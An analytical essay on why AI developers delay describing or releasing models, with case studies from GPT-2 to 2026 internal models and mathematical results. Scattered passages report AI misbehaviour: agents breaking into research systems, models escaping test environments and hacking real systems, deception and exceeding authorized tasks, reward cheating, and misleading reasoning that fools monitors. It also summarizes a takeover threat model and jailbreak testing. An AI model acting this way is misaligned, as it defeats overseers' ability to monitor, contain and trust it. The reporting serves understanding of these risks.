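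These statements are about slightly different decisions, since a company can explain how it trained a model without letting people download it. But Sutskever's remark to Kahn deserves extra weight, because safety is the more flattering reason and a company's chief scientist has little to gain by volunteering competition as a reason.

Competition therefore shaped what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4, but nothing suggests it delayed the announcement, since tuning and testing can explain the wait. People who followed the field had also known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on GPT-4, as Kahn pointed out, so silence would have hidden little about the company's progress.

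Competition is a weaker explanation for a long silence about a model than for a late paper about a method. A developer can announce a model with almost nothing but test results and still satisfy customers, whereas a methods paper has little left to publish once the method is removed.

### Using a model before anyone else can

Companies can also gain by using a model internally while keeping it from others. On 5 September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that "Astra was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available." He wrote that his team had become so much more productive that it had moved some of its plans forward by six months and would ship the results at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

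Liberty, who reproduces the post, asks whether this kind of lead grows faster than competitors can close it. If each unreleased model helps a company build the next one, the company could stay ahead even after releasing the current one. Competitors would always be paying for an older model than the one its developer was using.

Sottiaux was promoting a product that runs on Astra, and the only measurement in his post is the change of schedule. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the next day, reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. But Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that running time is not the same as useful research. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take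 a person four to eight hours still needed human help. The advantage may be large, but nobody has measured it against a competitor's progress.

The remark is better evidence about release delay than about publication delay. OpenAI could have described Astra in detail in July and still been the only company using it. A company that gains an advantage from internal use has a reason to postpone public release, because the advantage ends or starts to shrink when other people get access. Its reason to withhold a description would be that the description reveals a valuable recipe.

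Sottiaux described a benefit of the wait, but OpenAI could have gained a great deal from being Astra's only user without having waited for that reason. It had other reasons to move slowly that summer. On 20 July it shut down a service it needed for training, after discovering that agents had broken into its research systems, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra again because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and computing power for Astra-class training runs fell by a further 59% in the following week.

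Releasing a model also reveals some of how it was made. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil acknowledged that the company has to balance what users want against the risk that competitors will reverse-engineer its technology. So a company with an unusual method could want to delay the release as well as the paper.

### Why companies publish anyway

Secrecy also has disadvantages, or companies would describe far fewer models than they do. The most obvious is that customers can't buy a model they have never heard of. Releasing a model can also help a company improve the next one. OpenAI, for example, used feedback from ChatGPT's users to tune GPT-4, which a competitor without a popular chatbot could not easily have done.

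Investors also want to see progress. In his message about the change of leadership, Pichai mentions Google's earnings, the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users and upcoming models. Google had unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro that May, well before it was ready to ship. A company under pressure to show that it is keeping up may describe a model too early, whereas a simple theory of competition would predict a delay.

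Researchers build their reputations on published work, and DeepMind benefited from this for years. According to Sifted, it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford. Tom Hurd, the founder of the data company Zeki, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment problems had coincided with its stricter publication rules. By Zeki's count, in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two.

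The rules probably explain only a small part of that fall. The current and former employees Nolan interviewed blamed better offers elsewhere, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the race. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left in 2025, even though it had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than DeepMind had about Gopher. Plenty of good researchers are evidently willing to work at a secretive lab. The loss may be greater among those who joined DeepMind before ChatGPT because, as one former engineer put it, they thought they were joining a research lab.

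Finally, a secret loses its value once competitors discover it, and the company that waited to publish gets no credit. Hoffmann and colleagues called their methods easy to reproduce. Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to The Decoder. If so, the company also has less to gain from secrecy than it once did.

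Customers and investors mostly care about what a model can do, while other researchers want to know how it works. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a company to announce a model sooner but publish its method later.

### Signs that competition was the motive

Direct testimony is the best evidence, especially from people who took part in the decision and had no reason to prefer the answer they gave. Sutskever's comment on GPT-4 meets that standard, and the scientists' accounts of DeepMind's rules come close. For most models, outsiders have no comparable testimony and must look for patterns.

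One sign that competition caused a delay is a difference between papers from the same company. If DeepMind delays research to protect its products, its papers on generative AI should take longer to appear than its papers on, say, protein structure. Labs seldom disclose when researchers finished their work, but the newest references in a paper give a rough idea. A run of generative AI papers whose references all stop about six months before publication would suggest an embargo, particularly if the company's other papers had no such gap. Researchers sometimes add references at the last minute, so the absence of a gap would be weaker evidence that there was no embargo.

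The company should also have had something worth protecting. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August 2026. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), also by Nolan, three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to give coding enough priority. To an outsider, the delay could have looked like Google keeping a strong model for itself. Competition did matter, in the sense that Google's rivals had set a standard its models were struggling to meet, but secrecy had nothing to do with the delay, since Google had announced the model months earlier.

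The date of publication can also help show whether competition caused a delay. A company that was protecting a secret should become more willing to publish once a competitor reveals the same thing, or once it has a better method of its own. But companies now release models every few weeks, so almost any paper comes out shortly after something relevant. The timing is weak evidence unless the competitor's result closely matches what the company had been holding back.

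An observer also has to work out how much of the delay testing and writing don't explain. If they account for all of a six-week delay, there is nothing left for competition to explain, even at a very competitive company. The longer the unexplained part, the more seriously the observer should consider competition, although safety concerns or an ordinary backlog could also explain it.

### Gopher's year

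There is some evidence that DeepMind delayed describing Gopher for competitive reasons. It had a lead to protect, since Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 only 43.9%. It also waited until after Microsoft and Nvidia had described a model nearly twice Gopher's size, when it had less to gain from hiding that it could train a very large model.

DeepMind had little to hide about its method, because Gopher roughly followed the approach OpenAI had already published for GPT-3, including the 300 billion training tokens. When DeepMind described the model, it disclosed the hardware, the training hours, the data sources and a frank account of what had gone wrong. A company worried mainly about imitators would probably have left some of that out, as OpenAI later did. But DeepMind could have decided that the details had lost their value after a year, so the paper's openness counts against a competitive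 motive without ruling it out.

DeepMind had less commercial reason for secrecy in 2021 than it has now. It earned its money by selling services to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and from a few outside contracts, and its reputation depended heavily on its papers. Three months after describing Gopher, it published Chinchilla's formula, which was far more useful to competitors than anything in the Gopher paper. The accounts of the embargo date from 2025, when DeepMind was competing to sell chatbots, so they provide little evidence about its decisions in 2021.

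Competition may have caused some of Gopher's year-long delay, but the public record doesn't show whether it did, or for how many months. The most useful missing facts are when the researchers asked for permission to publish and when DeepMind gave it. If they asked in the autumn of 2021, the delay was mostly research and writing. If they asked in the spring, somebody decided to wait, and outsiders would still need to find out whether that person was worried about competitors or about how people might use the model.

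## How to judge a delay made for safety

Safety is the other common explanation for a long wait, but it explains a late release better than a late description. People can't misuse a model they have only read about, so a developer worried about misuse can describe a model immediately without releasing it. Safety is therefore a good explanation for DeepMind's refusal to release Gopher, but a poor explanation for why the company waited a year to describe it.

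A description can still help rivals. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) also concedes that secrecy gives a model some protection, presumably because thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of. But OpenAI described GPT-4 without giving the details needed to reproduce it, and a company could do the same with a dangerous model.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

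OpenAI set the pattern for safety delays with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it described on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news stories, impersonate others online or produce spam. It published a paper and the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity.

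OpenAI released the larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, just under nine months after the announcement. Between releases, it shared the model with a few research groups and looked for signs of misuse.

With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but there was some basis for the worry about misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version from May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, a rate the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

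The lack of misuse of GPT-2 doesn't show that the delay worked, because the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also couldn't control when others released a similar model. In August 2019, two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release therefore kept such a model from the public for at most six months.

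OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but, unlike with GPT-2, did not release the model itself. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back. They had to join a waiting list until November 2021, when OpenAI said better safeguards allowed it to open access. This restricted release lasted about twice as long as GPT-2's staged release.

OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, ban users or switch the model off, so the main reason to wait is to get those controls working. It can also charge for access, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the model on its servers even if safety doesn't require it. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was doing the safety work before announcing the model, and it described and released GPT-4 on the same day.

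### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic told the public about Claude Mythos Preview early but kept the model back for a long time, unlike the powerful, undisclosed models that people worried about secrecy at AI companies usually imagine. The system card came out on 7 April 2026, six weeks after staff began using a first version. Anthropic then restricted access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, chosen partners could use it to look for and fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

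In late June, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) that the public still could not use Mythos, four months after staff had started to. He thought Anthropic should have released it soon after training. By then the release delay was almost three times as long as the wait for the description, counting both from the first internal use. But because the description came out in April, anyone who maintained important software had known since then roughly what such a model could do, and could prepare for attackers to get one.

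On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, with strict limits on hacking-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), many users complained that the limits were too broad. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around the limits. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

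Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate the attacks it expects eventually, and it acknowledged that this policy had drawbacks. A company that only wanted an excuse to withhold a model would have had little reason to accept such drawbacks when it did launch one.

### Delays that governments impose

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other top model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, because blocking only foreign nationals would have required sorting the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. By several accounts this was the first export control on specific AI models, as The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* noted.

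The government did not explain its security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which mostly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not tell who was right without details of the government's case.

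The Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 had been off for 19 days and came back with a new classifier, a program that screens users' requests and the model's answers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The government had obtained a real change, though its value depends on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

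OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was a similar but milder case. On 26 June the company opened a restricted preview of Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, to about 20 partners approved by the US government (Constantin, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) attributes the scrutiny partly to Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. It adds that a government list of approved users went further than the voluntary reviews President Trump had set up on 2 June.

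OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called it the first leading US model to be approved for release through a government access process.

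Delays imposed by a government are easier to identify than those a company chooses, because the company has good reason to tell its customers who is responsible. They are poor evidence of how dangerous a model is, since officials may be acting on a single report, as they seem to have done with Fable 5. They also don't show what the company would have done without the government's involvement. OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June or waited another week or two for its own reasons.

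### The pauses of autumn 2026

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

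This is fairly strong evidence of a safety motive, because a named official admitted a specific failure and the model already had a release date. A company trying to hide its lead probably wouldn't announce that its new model was deceptive. But customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have shelved the model just to protect the quality of its product.

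Anthropic's pauses are harder to follow because it announced several at once. Amodei's November essay covers four separate measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. This lengthens the release delay.
- It held back one frontier model from full use by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
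- It will try out the 14-day wait before capabilities research on each model that "advances the frontier".
- It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. This adds nothing to the publication delay or the release delay, which haven't started yet.

Some news reports confused delaying a model before it is trained with holding back a finished one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens by describing the six weeks as a delay to the model's release and a limit on its use by employees. Anyone who relied on that opening would think Anthropic was holding a finished model until January, when it had not yet begun the main training run.

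*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspected the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

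Under the same model, the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very fast progress. It would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland's numbers depend on many guesses about how quickly AI speeds up its own development, so the ranking of the two measures is more useful than the exact figures.

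The evidence that Anthropic's restraint was sincere is mixed. It moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. That takes a lot of staff time and is difficult to fake. But Anthropic had just listed on the stock market, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It was also under pressure from safety advocates, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

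The rise in the share price weakens the argument that a company must be sincere because its restraint is expensive, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic paused for the money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. He says the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see.

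### Staff who would keep some models inside for good

These pauses were all meant to be temporary, but Mills (2026) reports for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees now doubt their companies can ever safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

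The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Companies have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and some have produced misleading reasoning that satisfies the monitors. Some staff think researchers can fix these problems, while others want to stop training new models entirely. There is also a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use.

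OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry is widespread, but not how many employees share it, especially because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Mills also doesn't identify the models, so we can't use her report to explain any particular delay. The report does raise doubts about internal-only models, because a model that a company can't control in its own tests may not be safe to use inside the company either.

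### The case against delaying only the release

METR had raised a similar objection almost two years earlier, arguing that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, and the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars, which are mainly dangerous once people drive them, but testing an AI model just before release comes too late for these risks. Theft remains possible even if the company stops using the model.

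The part of METR's argument about models misbehaving was largely a prediction in January 2025. Since then, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies have escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task, as CyberScoop reports. METR's claim that models can be dangerous before release is now well supported.

Lifland went further and argued that delaying release can make things worse. He was mainly concerned with an AI takeover, in which a model seizes power for itself or for a small group of people. His argument has six premises:

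1. A company puts each new model to work internally, including on AI research, before the public can use it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor, and can influence the goals that the successor ends up with.
3. A model able to take over would therefore get its goals largely from an earlier model that had automated AI research inside the company.
4. By the time the company was deciding whether to release the dangerous model, it would probably be too late. The model might behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway.
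5. Delaying public release does nothing to interrupt this process.
6. The delay also has costs, because society gets less time to react to new abilities, power collects in fewer hands, and outsiders can't use the best models for safety research or for making better collective decisions.

He concluded that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use, though he called this tentative.

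The first premise is easy to accept after Mythos Preview and OpenAI's internal use of Astra. The second and third are less certain. Models already help build their successors, but Amodei says they can't yet do it without human intervention. The people who design and check the training may notice if something goes wrong, but how likely they are to notice depends on the monitoring, which worried Mills' sources.

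The sixth premise depends on the assumption that people need to use a model to understand it. A full description provides some of the same warning, and Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview within weeks. Lifland would answer that people learn a model's true abilities only through wide use, and that giving access to a few partners misses most of the benefits. He has a point, since a system card covers what the developer thought to test, and millions of users will try many things it didn't. But a good description still reduces the loss in what society learns.

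METR and Lifland agree about the danger but recommend different remedies. METR wants companies to test models before widespread internal use, protect them against theft, monitor them closely and tell the public about dangerous capabilities, even for models they don't release. It still thinks testing before release is necessary. Someone could accept everything METR says about the danger of internal use and still think Anthropic was right to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

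### Misuse, defenders and rivals

The most obvious objection to Lifland is that public release also gives dangerous tools to criminals. He accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. He thinks the effect over the next one to five years is unclear, because regular releases show people the risks and let more of them work on defences. He expects delay to be harmful in the longer run. He also thought models at the level of Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe.

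That last judgement leaves out damage short of catastrophe. A model that is good at hacking could help criminals shut down hospitals. That wouldn't threaten civilization, but a company could reasonably wait a few months to prevent it. Anthropic admits that no current safeguard resists every jailbreak, which is another reason to wait. Even the best safeguards only make misuse slower and more expensive, so it helps if defenders fix the worst flaws before attackers get past the safeguards.

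Giving defenders time can therefore be a reason for or against a delay. Project Glasswing gave its partners a head start over attackers, who would have gotten access on the same day in a public release. But most software maintainers weren't partners, and OpenAI raised this objection when the government limited GPT-5.6. Lifland considers a permanent head start for defenders a possible strategy, but an expensive and fragile one. If a company later released several generations of progress at once, society would be less prepared than if it had received each improvement in turn.

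The balance also depends on the type of danger. Defenders can repair software once they know about a flaw, but no repair for a new disease is as quick, so Lifland expects biology to favour the attacker more than hacking does. But a model can refuse most requests about dangerous biology without hindering defenders, whereas refusing all requests about software flaws would stop much of the defensive work. On this account, a long restricted release makes more sense for hacking than for biology, provided that users can't get around the refusals.

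Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it helps rivals. Other companies can use a public model in their own AI research, or train their models on its answers (distillation). Both would speed up AI development and reduce the leader's advantage. He guesses that the benefits of release are still greater, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid helping rivals by delaying release, and an outsider could easily mistake it for a safety reason.

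Delaying a model's public release might later lead to limits on internal use. Lifland calls this very possible and asks people who support delays for this reason to say so openly. Anthropic's actions are some evidence for it. The company delayed the release of Mythos Preview in the spring and had limited its staff's use of another model by November, but the break-outs that summer could explain those limits just as well.

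### Should public use come first?

Patel (2026) proposes a rule based on this objection in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Amodei had suggested a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, and perhaps longer later on, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before the company could use it that way. Lifland had favoured a similar order in a footnote in June, at least for models nearly able to automate AI research.

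The rule would not require companies to release every model, and they could take as long as they needed to build safeguards. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for internal AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

The rule would have made a large difference for Mythos Preview. Staff first used the model on 24 February 2026, so a 14-day wait would have ended on 10 March. If Fable 5 counts as its public counterpart, Patel's 90 days would have run from 9 June to 7 September, or later if the 19 days of the government's ban didn't count.

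Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, because any problem a company must solve before release is one it must also solve before letting a model do AI research. If the company's monitors can't catch a user making a weapon, he reasons, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training.

That is only partly true. Public release exposes a model to huge numbers of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks looking for a jailbreak. A company's own researchers have little interest in making a bioweapon, and the company can check who they are. A model could therefore be safe for a few hundred vetted employees to use for research but unsafe for the public. Patel's argument is much stronger when the worry is that the model itself will misbehave, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, because vetting the users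 doesn't prevent that.

Defenders would do reasonably well under the rule. A company could still give them early access, but it would have a strong incentive to keep that stage short, because the 90 days would begin only with public release. Rivals are a bigger problem, because they could study or distil a model while its developer still couldn't use it for research. Refusals would help only until someone got around them, and a rule covering only American companies would give foreign competitors the same opportunity. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry.

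Regulators would also have to decide how similar the public and internal versions must be. A company could satisfy the rule without showing the public very much if a heavily restricted model counted, but requiring an identical model would force it to release the abilities it was most worried about.

Patel also gives reasons other than safety why companies might stop releasing their best models. A release takes a lot of work, including product design, legal review, arrangements with cloud companies and training for everyday tasks that don't matter to AI researchers. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first may decide the work isn't worth it. It may also fear a political reaction if each new model threatens more jobs. Outsiders could mistake either motive for caution.

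### A checklist of motives

A company's stated reason is weak evidence of why it delayed a model, since safety sounds better than competition, a backlog or a lack of chips. The stated reason may also be true but incomplete, because one delay can serve several purposes. Evidence of what the company did is more useful, and most of it is public by the time the model comes out.

- Did the developer describe the model while holding it back? If so, safety or a shortage of computing power is more likely than secrecy. If it said nothing at all for much longer than the usual one to three months, competition becomes more likely.
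- Did it name a danger and a condition for release? Outsiders can later check whether Anthropic's misuse classifiers improved. They can't check a promise to release a model "when it is ready".
- Did the safeguards change during the wait? New filters, outside tests or a retrained model suggest that the company used the time for safety. If it releases the same model with the same safeguards six months later, something else probably held it up.
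- Did the company restrict its own staff? It should have done so if it feared what the model might do by itself. If it feared misuse by outsiders, continued internal use is consistent with a safety motive, but it also gives the company a competitive advantage.
- Who got access first? Choosing people who defend software points to safety. Choosing the customers who pay most points to a shortage of computing power or to ordinary business. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had run out of chips, and GPT-4.5 went first to subscribers on its most expensive plan.
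- What were the price and usage limits at release? High prices and tight limits that loosen as new data centres open suggest that the company could not have served everyone earlier.
- Had the company missed earlier deadlines? Repeated delays without a named danger, as with Gemini 3.5 Pro, usually mean that the work was going slowly.
- Did a government ask for the delay? The company will normally say so, and the dates of the request and the approval show how much of the wait it caused.

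For Mythos Preview, most of the answers suggest that safety was the reason for the delay. Anthropic described the model within weeks, named hacking as the danger, gave access to people who could repair software and then launched a public model with stricter safeguards. Its staff kept using Mythos Preview throughout, so Anthropic probably gained an advantage over its rivals too. A shortage of chips could also have led Anthropic to restrict the release, and an outsider would need to know how much spare computing power it had that spring to rule that out.

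## How to read public signs of an unreleased model

A large AI developer almost always has a newer model than the ones it sells. Acharya and Delaney pointed out in August 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside the company before release. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the unreleased model is much better than the public ones, and at which tasks.

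Results that no public model can match are the best evidence that a lab has an unreleased model. Security incidents, staff remarks, unnamed leaderboard entries and chip purchases are weaker evidence, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

### The Olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had done well enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions. Like the students, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, and it worked without tools or the internet. It solved five of the six problems for 35 out of 42 points, and three former medallists had to agree on each grade.

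The score means more because the platform MathArena had just tested several public models on the same problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. OpenAI's own public models scored even lower. The problems were new, so no model could have memorized the answers.

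However, other researchers soon got Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, to solve five of the six problems by making it repeatedly check and revise its proofs. A public model's ordinary score is therefore a poor guide to what it can do when someone works hard to improve its results. Before concluding that a company has a much better model, an outsider should ask what a determined user could achieve with the public ones.

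The Olympiad score was not a preview of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August. Wei had said the two were separate, and Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu confirmed in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the new methods were not in GPT-5.

OpenAI's publication delay was probably short. Noam Brown, another member of the team, wrote that people at a leading lab usually know what the best models can do months before everyone else, but that this result was brand new and surprised even many of his colleagues. The team had started preparing only a few months before the contest. The release delay was longer. Wei said OpenAI didn't plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months, and Jerry Tworek, also at OpenAI, thought a release by the end of the year was possible.

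Tworek added that an earlier version of the same reinforcement learning system, with an older base model, had produced ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI announced that week. So the public was already using some of the work behind the unreleased model.

### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI moved from contest problems to open ones. Its announcement, *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, credits a new general-purpose reasoning model with disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI later mentioned in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

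Anthropic gave a similar sign in August. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that an unreleased Claude research model had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Proving it would show a lot about how prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had proved it for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and the model raised the figure to 67.2%. Anyone who noticed the news knew three months before the full proof that Anthropic had an unreleased model with unusual ability in number theory.

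OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for an unreleased model. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and was still training it when it announced its solution to the problem on 8 September. The publication delay was therefore negative, because the first description came before training ended. A model can hardly go from no training to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in under two weeks, so the August run probably started from an older pretrained model.

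The proof took about 88 hours. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, and Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

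Spending on that scale makes it hard to tell how much of the success came from a better model, because nobody outside OpenAI is known to have spent millions of dollars on the same problem with a public model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved another version of the Euler problem after almost a year of work with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had been public since July, so two expert mathematicians could get quite far with a model that anyone could buy.

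OpenAI published a chart with the result that is more useful for comparing the models. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), the chart shows that the internal model solved up to nearly 48% of a set of open mathematical problems, almost three times Astra's best score. OpenAI chose the problems, but both models were tested on the same ones.

In October OpenAI released several hundred more results from its internal model. In one way they are better evidence of a stronger model than the Navier–Stokes result is, because they took little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a public product. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt.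 Many mathematicians had access to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, yet they had not been solving open problems by the hundred, so most of the difference probably lies in the model.

Readers need the number of attempts to interpret the number of successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. That is impressive for open problems, but someone who had heard only about the 722 papers might expect the model to solve most of the problems it was given.

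### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 files and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

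Lean code looks much the same whoever wrote it, so readers cannot tell from the proof which model helped. Alpöge credited Claude, and Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version. He also contributed to the proof himself. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests he had been keeping up until then.

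Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the hypothesis without AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Masullo had been sharing work on it with other mathematicians for months, and that they are still checking the 900-page draft. If the draft is correct, an outsider could not have inferred from the existence of a proof alone that somebody had a very capable model. The strongest evidence is the proof together with the account of how Alpöge found it.

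Anthropic and OpenAI each announced their famous result within a week of finding it. Alpöge finished late on a Sunday, asked Dario Amodei for permission to announce the result, and announced it that Friday, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it.

### Why one great result doesn't show a generally stronger model

Mathematics suits AI better than most work does. A computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can reward a model for correct proofs millions of times without a person grading them. Williams considers the possibility of a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding.

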